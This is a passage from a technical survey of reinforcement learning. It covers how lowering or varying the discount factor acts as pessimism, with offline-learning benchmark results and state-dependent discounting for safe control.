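| γ = 0.99, jumps to the best state | 200 | 184.5 |

In the last three rows, the safe action leads by 15.5. The agent that expects lucky jumps has far higher estimates than the others but makes the same choice.

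The sign of an uncertainty penalty does affect the agent's choice. In the first section's example, subtracting the penalties led the agent to choose the action with 400 observations. Adding them gives 5.2 for that action and 8 for the one with 4 observations, so the agent switches to the poorly tested action. The equivalence that Hu and colleagues proved is therefore about values, and does not by itself imply that the agent's choices are pessimistic.

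Lowering γ still changes what the agent does, as the first two rows of the table show. Rearranging the worst-case equation shows which actions suffer. Compared with an update without jumps, each action loses

γε × (expected value of the next state − lowest value of any state)

This loss depends on how good the future looks after the action, not on how much data supports that prediction. If the jumps go to the best state, each action gains value instead of losing it, but actions with good futures gain the least, so the differences between actions are the same in both cases.

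*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It starts from the λ-return, a standard weighted average of estimates that each count the actual rewards for some number of steps and use a stored value for everything after that. Dropping the stored values leaves a return with a lower discount factor. The resulting estimates are too low, and the error is largest in states from which the agent will soon reach high-value states.

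They also prove a version of their theorem for methods that do not build a model, where lowering γ has the same effect on the optimal policy as averaging the value of the next state with any constant, which moves all the estimates closer together. The hidden penalty that Amit, Meir and Ciosek found pulls values towards zero, which looks pessimistic when rewards are positive, but in this averaged update, using 1,000 as the constant instead of zero would produce the same policy.

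### The prior implied by a lower discount factor

Rathnam and colleagues use their theorem to ask how strongly a lower discount factor overrides the data for each action. They compare it with a Dirichlet prior, a common way of expressing beliefs about probabilities before seeing data. Such a prior works like a set of imaginary observations, or pseudo-observations, that the agent adds to the real ones. If an action has n real observations and the prior contributes A pseudo-observations, the estimated transition probabilities are

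[n/(n + A)] × observed frequencies + [A/(n + A)] × prior probabilities

This has the same form as a model with jumps, with ε = A/(n + A). A planning discount factor γ_p, lower than the evaluation discount factor γ, corresponds to ε = (γ − γ_p)/γ. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for A gives

A = n × (γ − γ_p)/γ_p

With γ = 0.99 and γ_p = 0.9, A is a tenth of n, so an action with 100 observations gets 10 pseudo-observations and one with 5 gets 0.5. The action with 5 observations should get more, because its estimate is less certain. The table compares this implied prior with an ordinary prior of 10 pseudo-observations for every action.

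| Real observations | Pseudo-observations implied by γ_p = 0.9 | Weight of the implied prior | Weight of a fixed prior of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 9% | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% |

Rathnam and colleagues describe a lower discount factor as regularizing more strongly where there are more data. This is accurate if strength means the size of the prior, but the prior's weight in the final estimate is the same everywhere. Pessimism requires treating a poorly tested action more severely than a well-tested one, and a lower discount factor does not do this on either measure.

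The implied prior also gives every action the same transition probabilities. An agent that plans with a lower γ therefore behaves as if its choice of action affected the next state less than the data suggest. This is a poor assumption when, for example, one action reliably moves a robot left and another moves it right.

### Simulations with uneven data

Rathnam and colleagues used simulations to compare a lower discount factor with a uniform prior, which treats all next states as equally likely and adds the same number of pseudo-observations for every action. They estimated transition probabilities from each simulated dataset, treated the rewards as known, and measured the resulting policies' losses in the true environment. When every action had the same number of observations in every state, the two methods had identical losses, as the theorem predicts.

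They then generated 5,000 datasets for each of three environments, drawing starting states and actions at random, so some actions had more observations than others. The first environment was the family of random 10-state problems where Jiang and colleagues first showed the benefit of a lower discount factor. The second was River Swim, a row of six states where swimming left always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right goes against the current and leads to a larger one. The third was a 4 × 4 grid with random rewards.

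The uniform prior had clearly lower losses than the lower discount factor in the random problems and in River Swim, and similar losses in the grid. A lower discount factor can therefore do worse even when the data are only mildly uneven, as they were here. In River Swim, a prior that encoded which way each action usually moves the swimmer did even better than the uniform prior.

Rathnam and colleagues also propose setting ε separately for each action in each state. They choose the value that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities:

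ε = K/(K + n)

K is large when the outcomes of an action are close to uniformly random and 0 when they are fully predictable. Suppose there are 10 states and an action is equally likely to lead to either of two of them. K is then 1.25, so ε is 0.2 with 5 observations and about 0.01 with 100. A planning discount factor of 0.9 would set ε to 0.09 in both cases.

The formula needs the true transition probabilities, which the agent does not have. If it uses the observed frequencies, an action it has tried once looks fully predictable and gets no correction. In their tests, Rathnam and colleagues drew many sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data and chose the ε that worked best across them. This method matched or came close to the best fixed uniform prior in the three environments, without tuning.

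A similar benefit appeared in a simulator of chemotherapy for low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Each month, the agent decides whether to give the drug, and its reward is the reduction in tumour size minus a penalty for treatment. A lower discount factor and a uniform prior performed about equally well, but either could do much worse with a badly chosen ε. Setting ε separately for each action came close to the lowest loss that either achieved. In methods without a model, this approach did worse than a single fixed setting. One reason is that it minimized the error in each value separately, while a good policy depends on how the values compare.

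Rathnam and colleagues state that even their improved method does not meet the formal definitions of pessimism. Pessimistic value iteration can only lower an estimate, whereas their method pulls estimates towards a common value and can raise them. If the average value is 10 and a rarely tried action has an estimate of 2, their method raises that estimate. Unlike a lower discount factor, their method responds to uncertainty, but its response can make the agent more willing to take an unfamiliar action.

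### The guarantee for a lower discount factor

Hu and colleagues distinguish two uses of a lower discount factor, and prove a bound on the loss for each. In the first, the agent already uses pessimistic value iteration and lowers γ as well. With high probability,

loss ≤ R_max × (γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + [2c × R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √(C × d³ × ζ/N)

The first term is the loss from using a shorter horizon, as in Jiang and colleagues' bound. In the second, N is the number of observations, d is the number of features that describe the states and actions, ζ is a logarithmic factor and c is a constant. C measures how poorly the data cover what the best policy would do. Multiplying C by four is as bad as losing three quarters of the data, and either change favours a lower γ. The pessimism here comes from the penalty, and the discount factor acts as a regularizer.

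In the second use, the agent has no penalty and relies on the discount factor alone. Hu and colleagues set γ = (1 − ε)γ_eval, with ε proportional to √(dζ/N), and obtain

loss ≤ [c₃ × R_max/(1 − γ_eval)²] × √(C × d² × ζ/N)

where c₃ is another constant, and C and ζ have slightly different definitions. The argument resembles the one for penalties. If the true environment belongs to the set of models, the worst-case value of a policy is never higher than its true value. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, so its loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and that policy's worst-case value.

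This is a reasonable reply to the objection about jumps to the best state. A guarantee about a policy holds however the agent chose it, even if the agent was optimistic. The guarantee requires ample data, because ε has to be below 1. In the proof, ε grows as the rarest possible transition becomes rarer. If that transition has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent needs roughly 100 times as much data. The right discount factor also rises with the amount of data. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, if γ = 0.9 is right for one dataset, the right value for a dataset 100 times larger is about 0.98.

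The harder problem is making sure the set contains the true environment. A single ε has to be large enough for the action the agent knows least about, and the agent then applies it to every action. Hu and colleagues' proof avoids this by analysing a more general algorithm in which ε can vary between states and actions as long as its average over the data stays below a limit. An action that makes up 1% of the data can have an ε up to 100 times the limit if ε is zero for all the others.

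Hu and colleagues say that this algorithm has "only technical differences" from a lower discount factor, but for the question of pessimism the differences are important. As Rathnam and colleagues point out, their equivalence breaks down once ε varies between actions, because the extra term in the Bellman equation is no longer the same for all of them. The direction of the jump then matters. Suppose two actions each lead to a state worth 50, the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 100. The agent knows the first action well and gives it an ε of 0.02. It knows the second poorly and gives it an ε of 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

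| Direction of the jumps | Well-known action | Poorly known action |
|---|---|---|
| To the worst state | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| To the best state | 50.5 | 59.4 |

An agent prefers the action it knows well if it expects bad jumps, and the less familiar action if it expects good ones. The algorithm in the proof can therefore be pessimistic in the technical sense, but a single discount factor cannot represent the difference between 0.02 and 0.2.

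Hu and colleagues tested the pessimism effect in small environments, and their results fit this account. They used random problems with 900 states and 10 actions, and hid between 50% and 90% of the state-action pairs from the agent. Lowering γ made the value estimates more accurate, and the improvement was larger when they hid more pairs. The test measured errors in values but did not compare the quality of the resulting policies.

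The paper acknowledges that the discount factor is a "coarse" form of pessimism because one number affects every state and action. It gives this as the reason why lowering the discount factor alone, though it improved on an ordinary algorithm, did not match the best offline methods on standard robot-control benchmarks. It leaves discount factors that vary between transitions for future work.

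## Short horizons in learning from fixed datasets

Hu and colleagues also tried a lower discount factor on standard offline benchmarks. The main problem there is that an agent learning from a fixed dataset tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

### How untested actions come to look good

An offline agent usually estimates values with a neural network, which produces an estimate for every action, including those missing from the dataset. The estimates for missing actions are guesses, and some are too high. To update the value of a state, the agent uses the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state, so it tends to pick overestimates. Suppose the next state has ten actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average 0, but the largest of the ten is about 1.5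 on average, so the agent values the next state at about 1.5 on average instead of 0.

An offline agent can't try the overrated action and correct the estimate, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states. If each step adds an overestimate of b to the error already in the next state's value, the total error E is

E = γ(E + b), so E = γb/(1 − γ)

With b = 1, the accumulated error E falls from 99 at γ = 0.99 to 19 at γ = 0.95. Distant rewards also contribute less to the value, but rewards over the next few steps keep most of their weight, so they count for more relative to the error.

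Most offline algorithms try to reduce b itself. Some subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as pessimistic value iteration does. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes using a lower bound on each value instead. Other algorithms keep the agent's actions close to the recorded ones. A designer can lower γ in addition to using such a method or instead of using one, and Hu and colleagues tried both.

### A lower discount factor on robot-control data

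The experiments used D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated robots. On its scale, a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The robots were a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Each training set contained 50 trajectories from a partly trained policy and between 0 and 100 noisy trajectories, which were fragments of random behaviour.

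Hu and colleagues tested three algorithms. BCQ chooses only from actions that a model of the recorded behaviour would produce. TD3+BC adds a term to the agent's objective that favours imitating the data. COMBO learns a model of the environment, trains partly on simulated experience, and lowers the values of actions outside the data. They compared γ = 0.99 with γ = 0.95, except on the hopper, where BCQ and COMBO used 0.9 as the lower value. They averaged each score over three random seeds.

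| Robot and algorithm | No noise, γ = 0.99 | No noise, lower γ | 100 noisy trajectories, γ = 0.99 | 100 noisy trajectories, lower γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, BCQ | 52.8 | 40.3 | 1.0 | 41.6 |
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Hopper, COMBO | 1.5 | 53.5 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| Walker, BCQ | 59.6 | 51.5 | 18.6 | 52.1 |
| Walker, TD3+BC | 62.0 | 52.2 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Walker, COMBO | 26.1 | 65.5 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
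| Half-cheetah, BCQ | 40.2 | 42.1 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Half-cheetah, TD3+BC | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| Half-cheetah, COMBO | 32.6 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

For BCQ and TD3+BC on the hopper and the walker, a lower γ reduced scores by between 1 and 13 points when the data were clean but prevented a collapse when they were noisy. COMBO improved with a lower γ on both robots even without added noise, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise in the data generated by its learned model. On the half-cheetah, the choice of γ made little difference.

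They also varied the amount of good data, training TD3+BC on 100 noisy trajectories and up to 1,000 from the partly trained policy. The best γ rose with the number of good trajectories, as the planning-loss bound predicts, and they recommend a higher γ for large datasets such as the full D4RL sets. The best γ also rose when the algorithm imitated the data more strongly, so lowering γ and strengthening imitation partly substitute for each other as forms of regularization.

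To test a lower γ without another offline method, they used SAC-N, which trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. With two networks, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score on all five half-cheetah datasets. The gains ranged from 2.5 points on expert data to 27.5 on a mixed dataset, where the score at 0.99 was 0.6.

The largest gains came from a simulated robotic hand, using 50 networks. On expert recordings of opening a door, the score rose from 2.2 to 106.4 with γ = 0.9. On recordings of turning a pen, it rose from 3.6 to 97.1 with γ = 0.95. But the discount factor was not the only source of pessimism in these tests, because the method also used the lowest of the 50 networks' estimates. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest is on average about 2.2 standard deviations below their mean, which is a substantial penalty where the networks disagree.

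On a third task, moving a ball to a target, the score stayed near zero, at 0.4 before the change and 0.5 after. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reproduces figures from earlier work in which copying expert recordings of this task scores about 101. The expert data therefore contained a good policy that SAC-N did not find with either discount factor.

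### Later results with a higher discount factor

Hu and colleagues also tested mazes in which a four-legged robot receives a reward only at the goal. They used an algorithm that learns from recorded actions alone, and increased the goal reward in the larger mazes. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 raised the success rate from 37.8% to 45.7% in the largest maze and made little difference in the smaller ones.

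A year later, Tarasov and colleagues found a strong effect in the opposite direction on the same family of mazes. Their algorithm, ReBRAC, adds several design changes to TD3+BC, including deeper networks and layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. It scored 75.3 on average with γ = 0.999 and 21.0 with γ = 0.99, with everything else unchanged.

A higher γ helps here because the reward is far away. A reward 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.007 at γ = 0.99 and 0.61 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, the agent has to choose between actions whose values differ by very small amounts, and the network's errors can easily hide these differences.

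But raising γ did not help by itself. When Tarasov and colleagues made only that change to the original TD3+BC, its score went from 18.5 to 17.5. ReBRAC without layer normalization scored 0 at the higher γ. By the formula for accumulated error, γ = 0.999 multiplies an overestimate by 999, so such a long horizon works only if something else keeps the error at each step small. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that stronger imitation raises the best γ. A low γ partly compensates for an algorithm that controls its errors poorly, and the best γ rises as that control improves.

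### Fewer bootstraps instead of a lower discount factor

More data reduces the errors from small samples, but an imperfect network still makes an error at every bootstrapped update. Park and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving offline algorithms up to one billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. Their tasks included guiding a humanoid robot through a maze, moving eight cubes with a robot arm, and solving a puzzle in which pressing a button changes the lights around it.

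Standard algorithms often stopped improving well below full success. Making the networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this, nor did training for longer or changing the learning rate. In the simple chain from the first section, learners that used one-step and 64-step updates had similar training errors, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values. These value errors also grew with distance from the end of the chain, as expected if bootstrapping accumulates them.

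Park and colleagues then replaced one-step updates with n-step returns, which add up n recorded rewards before using a stored estimate. Their algorithm SHARSA also shortens the policy's horizon. It uses a model of the recorded behaviour to propose 32 subgoals, selects the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates recorded actions that lead to it. The table gives success rates on a puzzle with 20 buttons, where n was 25.

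| Recorded steps | One-step updates | 25-step returns | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The algorithms' settings were tuned on the largest dataset, which may explain part of the failure at one million steps. Even so, the shorter chain of updates helped only when data were plentiful, whereas a lower discount factor helped most when data were scarce.

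All these runs used γ = 0.999, so distant rewards kept their weight. Suppose each bootstrapped update adds an overestimate of b. With n-step returns, the accumulated error is

E = γⁿ(E + b), so E = γⁿb/(1 − γⁿ)

At γ = 0.999, this gives 999b for one-step updates and about 39b for 25-step returns. A designer who kept one-step updates could limit the error equally well by lowering γ to 0.999²⁵, or about 0.975, but a reward 500 steps away would then have a weight of about 0.000004, instead of the 0.61 it keeps with 25-step returns.

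On the eight-cube task, one-step updates and n-step returns both had a success rate of 0% with a billion steps. Imitation with subgoals reached 27% and SHARSA 21%. The policy itself was hard to learn here because the right action depends in a complicated way on a distant goal. A nearby subgoal makes the choice simpler. None of the methods fully solved all four tasks.

### When short segments hide the better action

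An n-step return still includes a stored estimate of the rewards that come after the first n. A learner trained only on short segments, without such an estimate, can lose information that no amount of data will restore. Nidadala and Guthi construct an environment where this happens.

The agent starts in a room with two doors, left and right. Both lead into the same corridor, where the agent can only walk forward through rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it took the left door and 0 if it took the right one. All other rewards are 0. The dataset contains many examples of both choices, but the training program cuts each recording into a segment that starts in room 1 and ends in room 4. The segment does not show which door the agent used, and the rooms look the same either way.

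Every segment in the dataset is therefore identical:

room 1 → room 2 → room 3 → room 4, with no reward

This segment appears with probability 1 after either door, so observing it a million times gives no evidence about which door is better. A second environment in which the right door leads to the reward would produce the same segments, so the learner would make the same choice in both environments and be wrong in at least one. A larger network or a pessimistic penalty would not help.

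An agent can still use this information under heavy discounting. If it saw whole episodes and planned with γ = 0.5, it would value the left door at 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the right door at 0, so it would correctly go left.

The counterexample works only if the segments omit the first action and the later states don't reveal it. If the rooms had shown which choice was made, for example by their colour, and the data had included the first and last steps, a learner could have passed the reward back from room to room by bootstrapping. The result therefore applies to training pipelines that crop recordings or compress their states without checking whether an early decision remains visible, but it does not refute Park and colleagues' use of n-step returns.

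### Long rollouts in a learned model

Generating the missing experience is another way to rely less on bootstrapping. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) train a model of the environment on the dataset and let the agent practise inside it. Designers usually keep these imagined trajectories, or rollouts, short because the model's errors compound. Ni and colleagues found that short rollouts can cause severe overestimation if nothing penalises the agent for unfamiliar actions.

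After a rollout of H steps, the target for an action's value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H × (stored estimate for the final state)

The stored estimate is the part of the target most prone to overestimation. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after a 5-step rollout and 0.08 after a 256-step rollout, where most of the target comes from rewards predicted by the model. A longer rollout therefore reduces overestimation as long as those predictions are reasonably accurate.

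To keep rollouts accurate, Ni and colleagues' algorithm trains 100 models and stops a rollout when their predictions of the next step disagree too much. Of the several thresholds they tried, the most permissive stopped a rollout only if disagreement exceeded the highest level found in the dataset, and rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps. The strictest stopped a rollout if disagreement exceeded the level that 90% of the recorded steps stay below. On 12 D4RL datasets of running and walking robots, the average score was 80.1 with the permissive threshold and 22.5 with the strict one. In the failed runs, the estimated values were far above what the agent achieved.

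This is compatible with Park and colleagues' recommendation of a shorter horizon, because the two groups use "horizon" for different quantities. Both shorten the chain of bootstrapped estimates, Park and colleagues by adding up more recorded rewards and Ni and colleagues by adding up more imagined ones. The agent chooses the imagined actions itself, so the imagined rewards do not depend on how well whoever produced the recorded data behaved, though they do depend on the quality of the model.

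Ni and colleagues designed their agent to plan for the average of the models that fit the data, not pessimistically for the worst one. It also remembers what has happened so that it can adapt after deployment. In their example with two slot machines, the dataset shows that one pays out half the time and contains nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the known machine. Their agent briefly tries the unknown one and then settles on whichever pays better, so it loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

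### Choosing which recorded actions to follow

Because n-step returns follow the recorded behaviour, they include the effects of its mistakes. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate formula for the trade-off between these effects and the errors from bootstrapping.

A state's estimated value can differ from the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In a deterministic task without discounting, the error in the first state's value equals the sum of these differences along the trajectory. In a task of 1,000 steps, independent random differences of about 0.1 give a typical error of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. If every difference were an overestimate of 0.1, the error would be 100.

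With n-step returns and random gaps, the formula is

(error in the first state)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

H is the number of steps in the task, L is the average squared training error, and A is how much worse the recorded actions are, on average, than the agent's own. As n grows, the first term falls because there are fewer bootstrapped updates, while the second rises because each return includes more of the mistakes in the recorded actions. The table shows the typical error for H = 1,000 and L = 0.01.

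| Rewards added before bootstrapping | Recorded actions worse by 0.001 | Recorded actions worse by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

Longer returns help when the recorded behaviour is nearly as good as the agent's and do harm when it is not. Since one dataset can contain both kinds of behaviour, Xu and colleagues decide at each step whether to extend the return. Their algorithm proposes several alternative actions using a model of the recorded behaviour. If the recorded action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best alternative, the return continues through the recorded action. Otherwise the return stops and uses a stored estimate.

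After offline training followed by online practice, this method reached an average success rate of 74% on six groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 49% for the best fixed return length tested. After offline training alone, its success rate was 40%. A version that used the same long windows but never stopped a return early performed worst on average. The successful method extended few of its returns, and 77% used only one reward.

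On a second benchmark, with episodes of up to 5,000 steps, they set γ to 0.9999, which gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. A version of the method that treats 25 actions as one decision reached 82%, compared with 53% for fixed 100-step returns. These results again came after online practice and used a single random seed. One weakness is that the algorithm evaluates recorded actions with its own value estimates, so if it overrates a bad action, it will follow that action and include the resulting loss.

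### Which datasets favour a shorter horizon

The case for lowering γ is strongest when the dataset is small or noisy, the algorithm does little to prevent overestimation, and the rewards that matter arrive soon. Hu and colleagues' noisy hopper data meet these conditions. A large dataset for a task with a distant goal favours a γ close to 1 and fewer bootstrapped updates. The choice between recorded and imagined rewards for those updates depends on how competent the recorded behaviour was and how much of the environment it covered.

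Coverage also affects whether an agent needs pessimism. Ni and colleagues divided 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and the range of situations it covered. Their method was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. On one of these narrow datasets, adding an uncertainty penalty raised the hopper's score from 54.2 to 105.8. When the data cover a narrow but fairly good way of acting, staying close to it is often better.

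These comparisons are less useful for choosing γ than they seem. Hu and colleagues used different lower values for different tasks, and Ni and colleagues tuned some of their settings by running policies in the true environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset can't do. A γ that makes learning succeed on one dataset can also lower the score on another by 10 points.

The scores measure reliability, but an average can hide large differences between training runs. On one walker dataset, Ni and colleagues' method scored 106.4, compared with the previous best of 95.5, but its standard deviation across runs was 23.0, while the earlier method's was 0.4.

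Benchmark scores, like planning loss, do not measure safety, because they omit any harm that the reward omits. Trying the unknown slot machine uses up a few rounds of play, but in a hospital, trying an untested treatment to see what happens may be what the designer wanted the agent to avoid. A benchmark also can't show that a method ignores delayed harm if none of the tasks include it. Nidadala and Guthi therefore recommend testing separately whether an agent can connect an early action with a much later consequence.

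## Discounts that vary by state, and the sign of the reward

A single discount factor applies to every state, however accurate the agent's model is there. The factor can instead vary by state, so that the agent looks far ahead where its model is reliable and only a few steps ahead where it isn't. Whether this makes the agent more cautious depends on the sign of the rewards. If they are negative, the rule can draw the agent towards the states it was meant to avoid.

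### How a varying discount works

A state-dependent discount gives each state its own factor, γ(s). More general versions let the factor depend on the action as well, γ(s, a), or on the whole transition, γ(s, a, s′). The weight of a reward is then the product of all the factors the agent has met on the way to it:

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + γ₀γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

If the agent passes through states with factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.99, the next reward has a weight of 0.49. One doubtful state roughly halves the weight of every later reward, even if the agent has learned the later states well. When the factor depends on the transition, the end of an episode is a transition with a factor of 0 and needs no separate treatment.

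Pitis argues that rational preferences allow this kind of discounting. The preferences are between prospects, each a starting state together with a plan for acting from there. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory. They imply that a numerical scale can represent the agent's preferences between gambles, and that only the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

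The axiom that produces discounting is dynamic consistency. Suppose an agent is about to take a certain action and is comparing plans for what to do afterwards. Its ranking of those plans must be the same just before the action as just after it, when it does not yet know which state it will reach. There is a utility scale for each of these two moments. Because they rank the same gambles in the same way, they can differ only in zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Therefore

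utility before the action = R + Γ × expected utility after it

R is the difference in zero points and acts as the reward. Γ is the ratio of the units and acts as the discount factor. Γ must be positive, but it can vary by state and action, and it can be 1 or greater.

Ordinary constant discounting satisfies all seven axioms, so it is rational, but the axioms do not require it. Pitis gives an example of reasonable preferences that it cannot represent. A person walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and routes that include jumps have their own utilities. With γ = 0.9, rewards that give the best routes their correct utilities also give staying on the high path a utility of −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses the preference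 between them. This reversal happens at every constant γ below 1.

This does not harm an agent that always acts optimally. Pitis proves that for any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function assigns the right value to the best policy and to each single departure from it. An agent that falls short of the best policy may still misrank the policies it can reach.

In earlier derivations of the same equation, the factor can never exceed 1. If it were 1.1 for some action, an agent could keep repeating that action and multiply the utility of whatever came next by 1.1 each time. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot repeat an opening pawn move. His last axiom requires only that the distant future eventually stops mattering.

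### When values stay finite

Economists allow discount factors above 1 because some of their models of recessions require people to value the future more than the present for a while. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, Stachurski and Zhang (2020) give a condition under which such models still have finite values and an optimal policy. The condition, which they call eventual discounting, is that for some number of steps, the expected product of the discount factors over those steps is below 1 from every starting state.

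In one model they discuss, the discount factor starts at 1.02 and stays there with a probability of at most 0.82 per step. Otherwise it drops permanently to a value below 1. The condition holds because the product of 1.02 and the probability of staying is at most about 0.84. If that probability were 0.99, the product would be about 1.01 and the condition would fail.

When there are finitely many states, one can test whether values are finite by multiplying each state's discount factor by each of its transition probabilities, arranging the results in a matrix, and checking that the largest eigenvalue is below 1. An average discount factor below 1 is not enough. In one process that Stachurski and Zhang consider, the factor averages about 0.95 but tends to stay high or low for long stretches. The expected product of the factors grows by about 0.6% per step in the long run, so values are not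 finite.

In these models, the discount factor follows a process that the agent cannot influence, whereas in the safety proposals the agent's actions determine which discount factors it encounters.

### Pessimism that assumes the worst is zero

The safety proposal is to discount more heavily where the model may be wrong or the state is dangerous. In the earlier example, two actions each lead to a state worth 50, one well known and the other poorly known. If the agent uses a factor of 0.97 for the first and 0.79 for the second, it values them almost exactly as it did when it expected jumps to a worst state worth 0. Lowering the factor in proportion to uncertainty can therefore make an agent pessimistic in the technical sense.

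The equivalence holds only because the worst state has a value of 0. Discounting a value always moves it towards 0, which is the worst outcome only if no state has a negative value. The per-action regularization of Rathnam and colleagues is a different method because it changes the transition probabilities and leaves the discount factor unchanged.

### Setting the horizon by model error

When a model may be unreliable in some states, the mildest response is to simulate fewer steps with it there, without discounting the future more heavily. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for an agent that simulates several steps in a model and then uses a stored value estimate for the rest. They vary the number of simulated steps by state and keep the discount factor fixed.

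The error from simulating h steps is provably at most a constant times the discounted sum of the model's one-step errors over those steps. This sum has the same form as a value, with model error in place of reward, so the agent can learn it from experience with ordinary bootstrapped updates. The agent then averages the estimates from simulations of 0, 1, 2 and more steps, giving each a weight that falls exponentially with its predicted error. At the paper's setting, a simulation with a predicted error of 0.03 gets about 5% of the weight of one with no predicted error.

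In one test, an agent had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, using a model that was correct in three rooms and completely random in the fourth. Xiao and colleagues' method learned to simulate almost nothing in the fourth room. The agent using it reached the goal reliably after less experience than an agent without a model, while an agent that always simulated five steps failed to learn. But when the agents had to learn their model during training, varying the horizon didn't help until Xiao and colleagues trained the model only on the half of the data with the lowest predicted errors.

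Because a stored estimate replaces the missing steps, a short horizon does not pull values towards zero. If every reward rises by the same amount, the values for all simulation lengths rise equally once the stored estimates have adjusted. The method therefore avoids the problem with signs, but it is also not pessimistic, since it gives the agent no reason to avoid the fourth room.

### A discount that drops to zero

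At the other extreme, a designer can set the discount factor to 0 in an unsafe state, so that nothing after it counts. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use such a discount to train a backup policy for a robot. The policy has to steer the robot into a small region where a simple controller is certain to keep it safe. With β as the discount factor, the safe-arrival value of a state is

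- 1 if the robot is in that region
- 0 if the robot is in an unsafe state
- β × the value of the next state otherwise.

A robot that arrives safely after N steps has a value of β^N, and one that enters an unsafe state before arriving has a value of 0. At β = 0.99, arriving in 10 steps is worth 0.90 and arriving in 50 steps is worth 0.61. Since no outcome can be worth less than 0, failure is always the worst result.

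Yun and colleagues assume that the robot moves deterministically. With random movements, the discount could favour a risky shortcut. At β = 0.99, a 70% chance of arriving in 10 steps and a 30% chance of failing is worth 0.63, while certain arrival in 50 steps is worth 0.61. A β closer to 1 would correct this. At 0.999, the slow route is worth 0.95 and the shortcut 0.69.

The safety guarantee comes from a separate final layer. While the robot is doing its task, this layer replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy reach safety. In 10,000 test episodes, a simulated quadrotor flew loops under a 3-metre ceiling without breaking through it. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, no episode was safe. The safe-arrival value contributed a better backup policy, which recovered from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed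 one. This gave the quadrotor more room to move, and its position error fell by more than half.

### Learning the discount factor

A designer may not know which states should have a lower discount factor. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to set a factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state while the agent learns its task.

The natural way to train such a network is to reduce the error in the Bellman equation, which is the gap between the stored value of a state and

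reward + γ(s) × stored value of the next state

This fails because the network controls part of the target that is meant to correct it. It can lower γ(s) to shrink the influence of the next state's noisy value, and so reduce the error without learning anything about the state. In a test with a simulated robot, the network output nearly the same factor in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014. Without additional penalties on the network's output, the factor fell to its minimum of 0.9 in every state. It still fell to 0.9 when the error was measured on data held back from the value update.

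Wang and colleagues instead compare the one-step target with a five-step return, which uses a separate reference discount factor that the network cannot directly change. The best γ(s) is then the one that makes the two agree:

γ(s) = (five-step return − reward)/(stored value of the next state)

With a reward of 1, a next state worth 50 and a five-step return of 49, the discount factor is (49 − 1)/50 = 0.96. With a five-step return of 46, it would be 0.9. The factor learned this way varied about 15 times as much across states.

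The test was a navigation task in which the robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The weight of a penalty was adjusted during training to try to keep the cost below 25. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five random seeds for agents trained with the standard algorithm SAC.

| How the agent discounts | Reward | Cost | Average factor |
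|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 52.5 ± 40.8 | 0.99 |
| Lower where two value networks disagree | 27.5 ± 1.2 | 37.5 ± 32.9 | 0.9495 |
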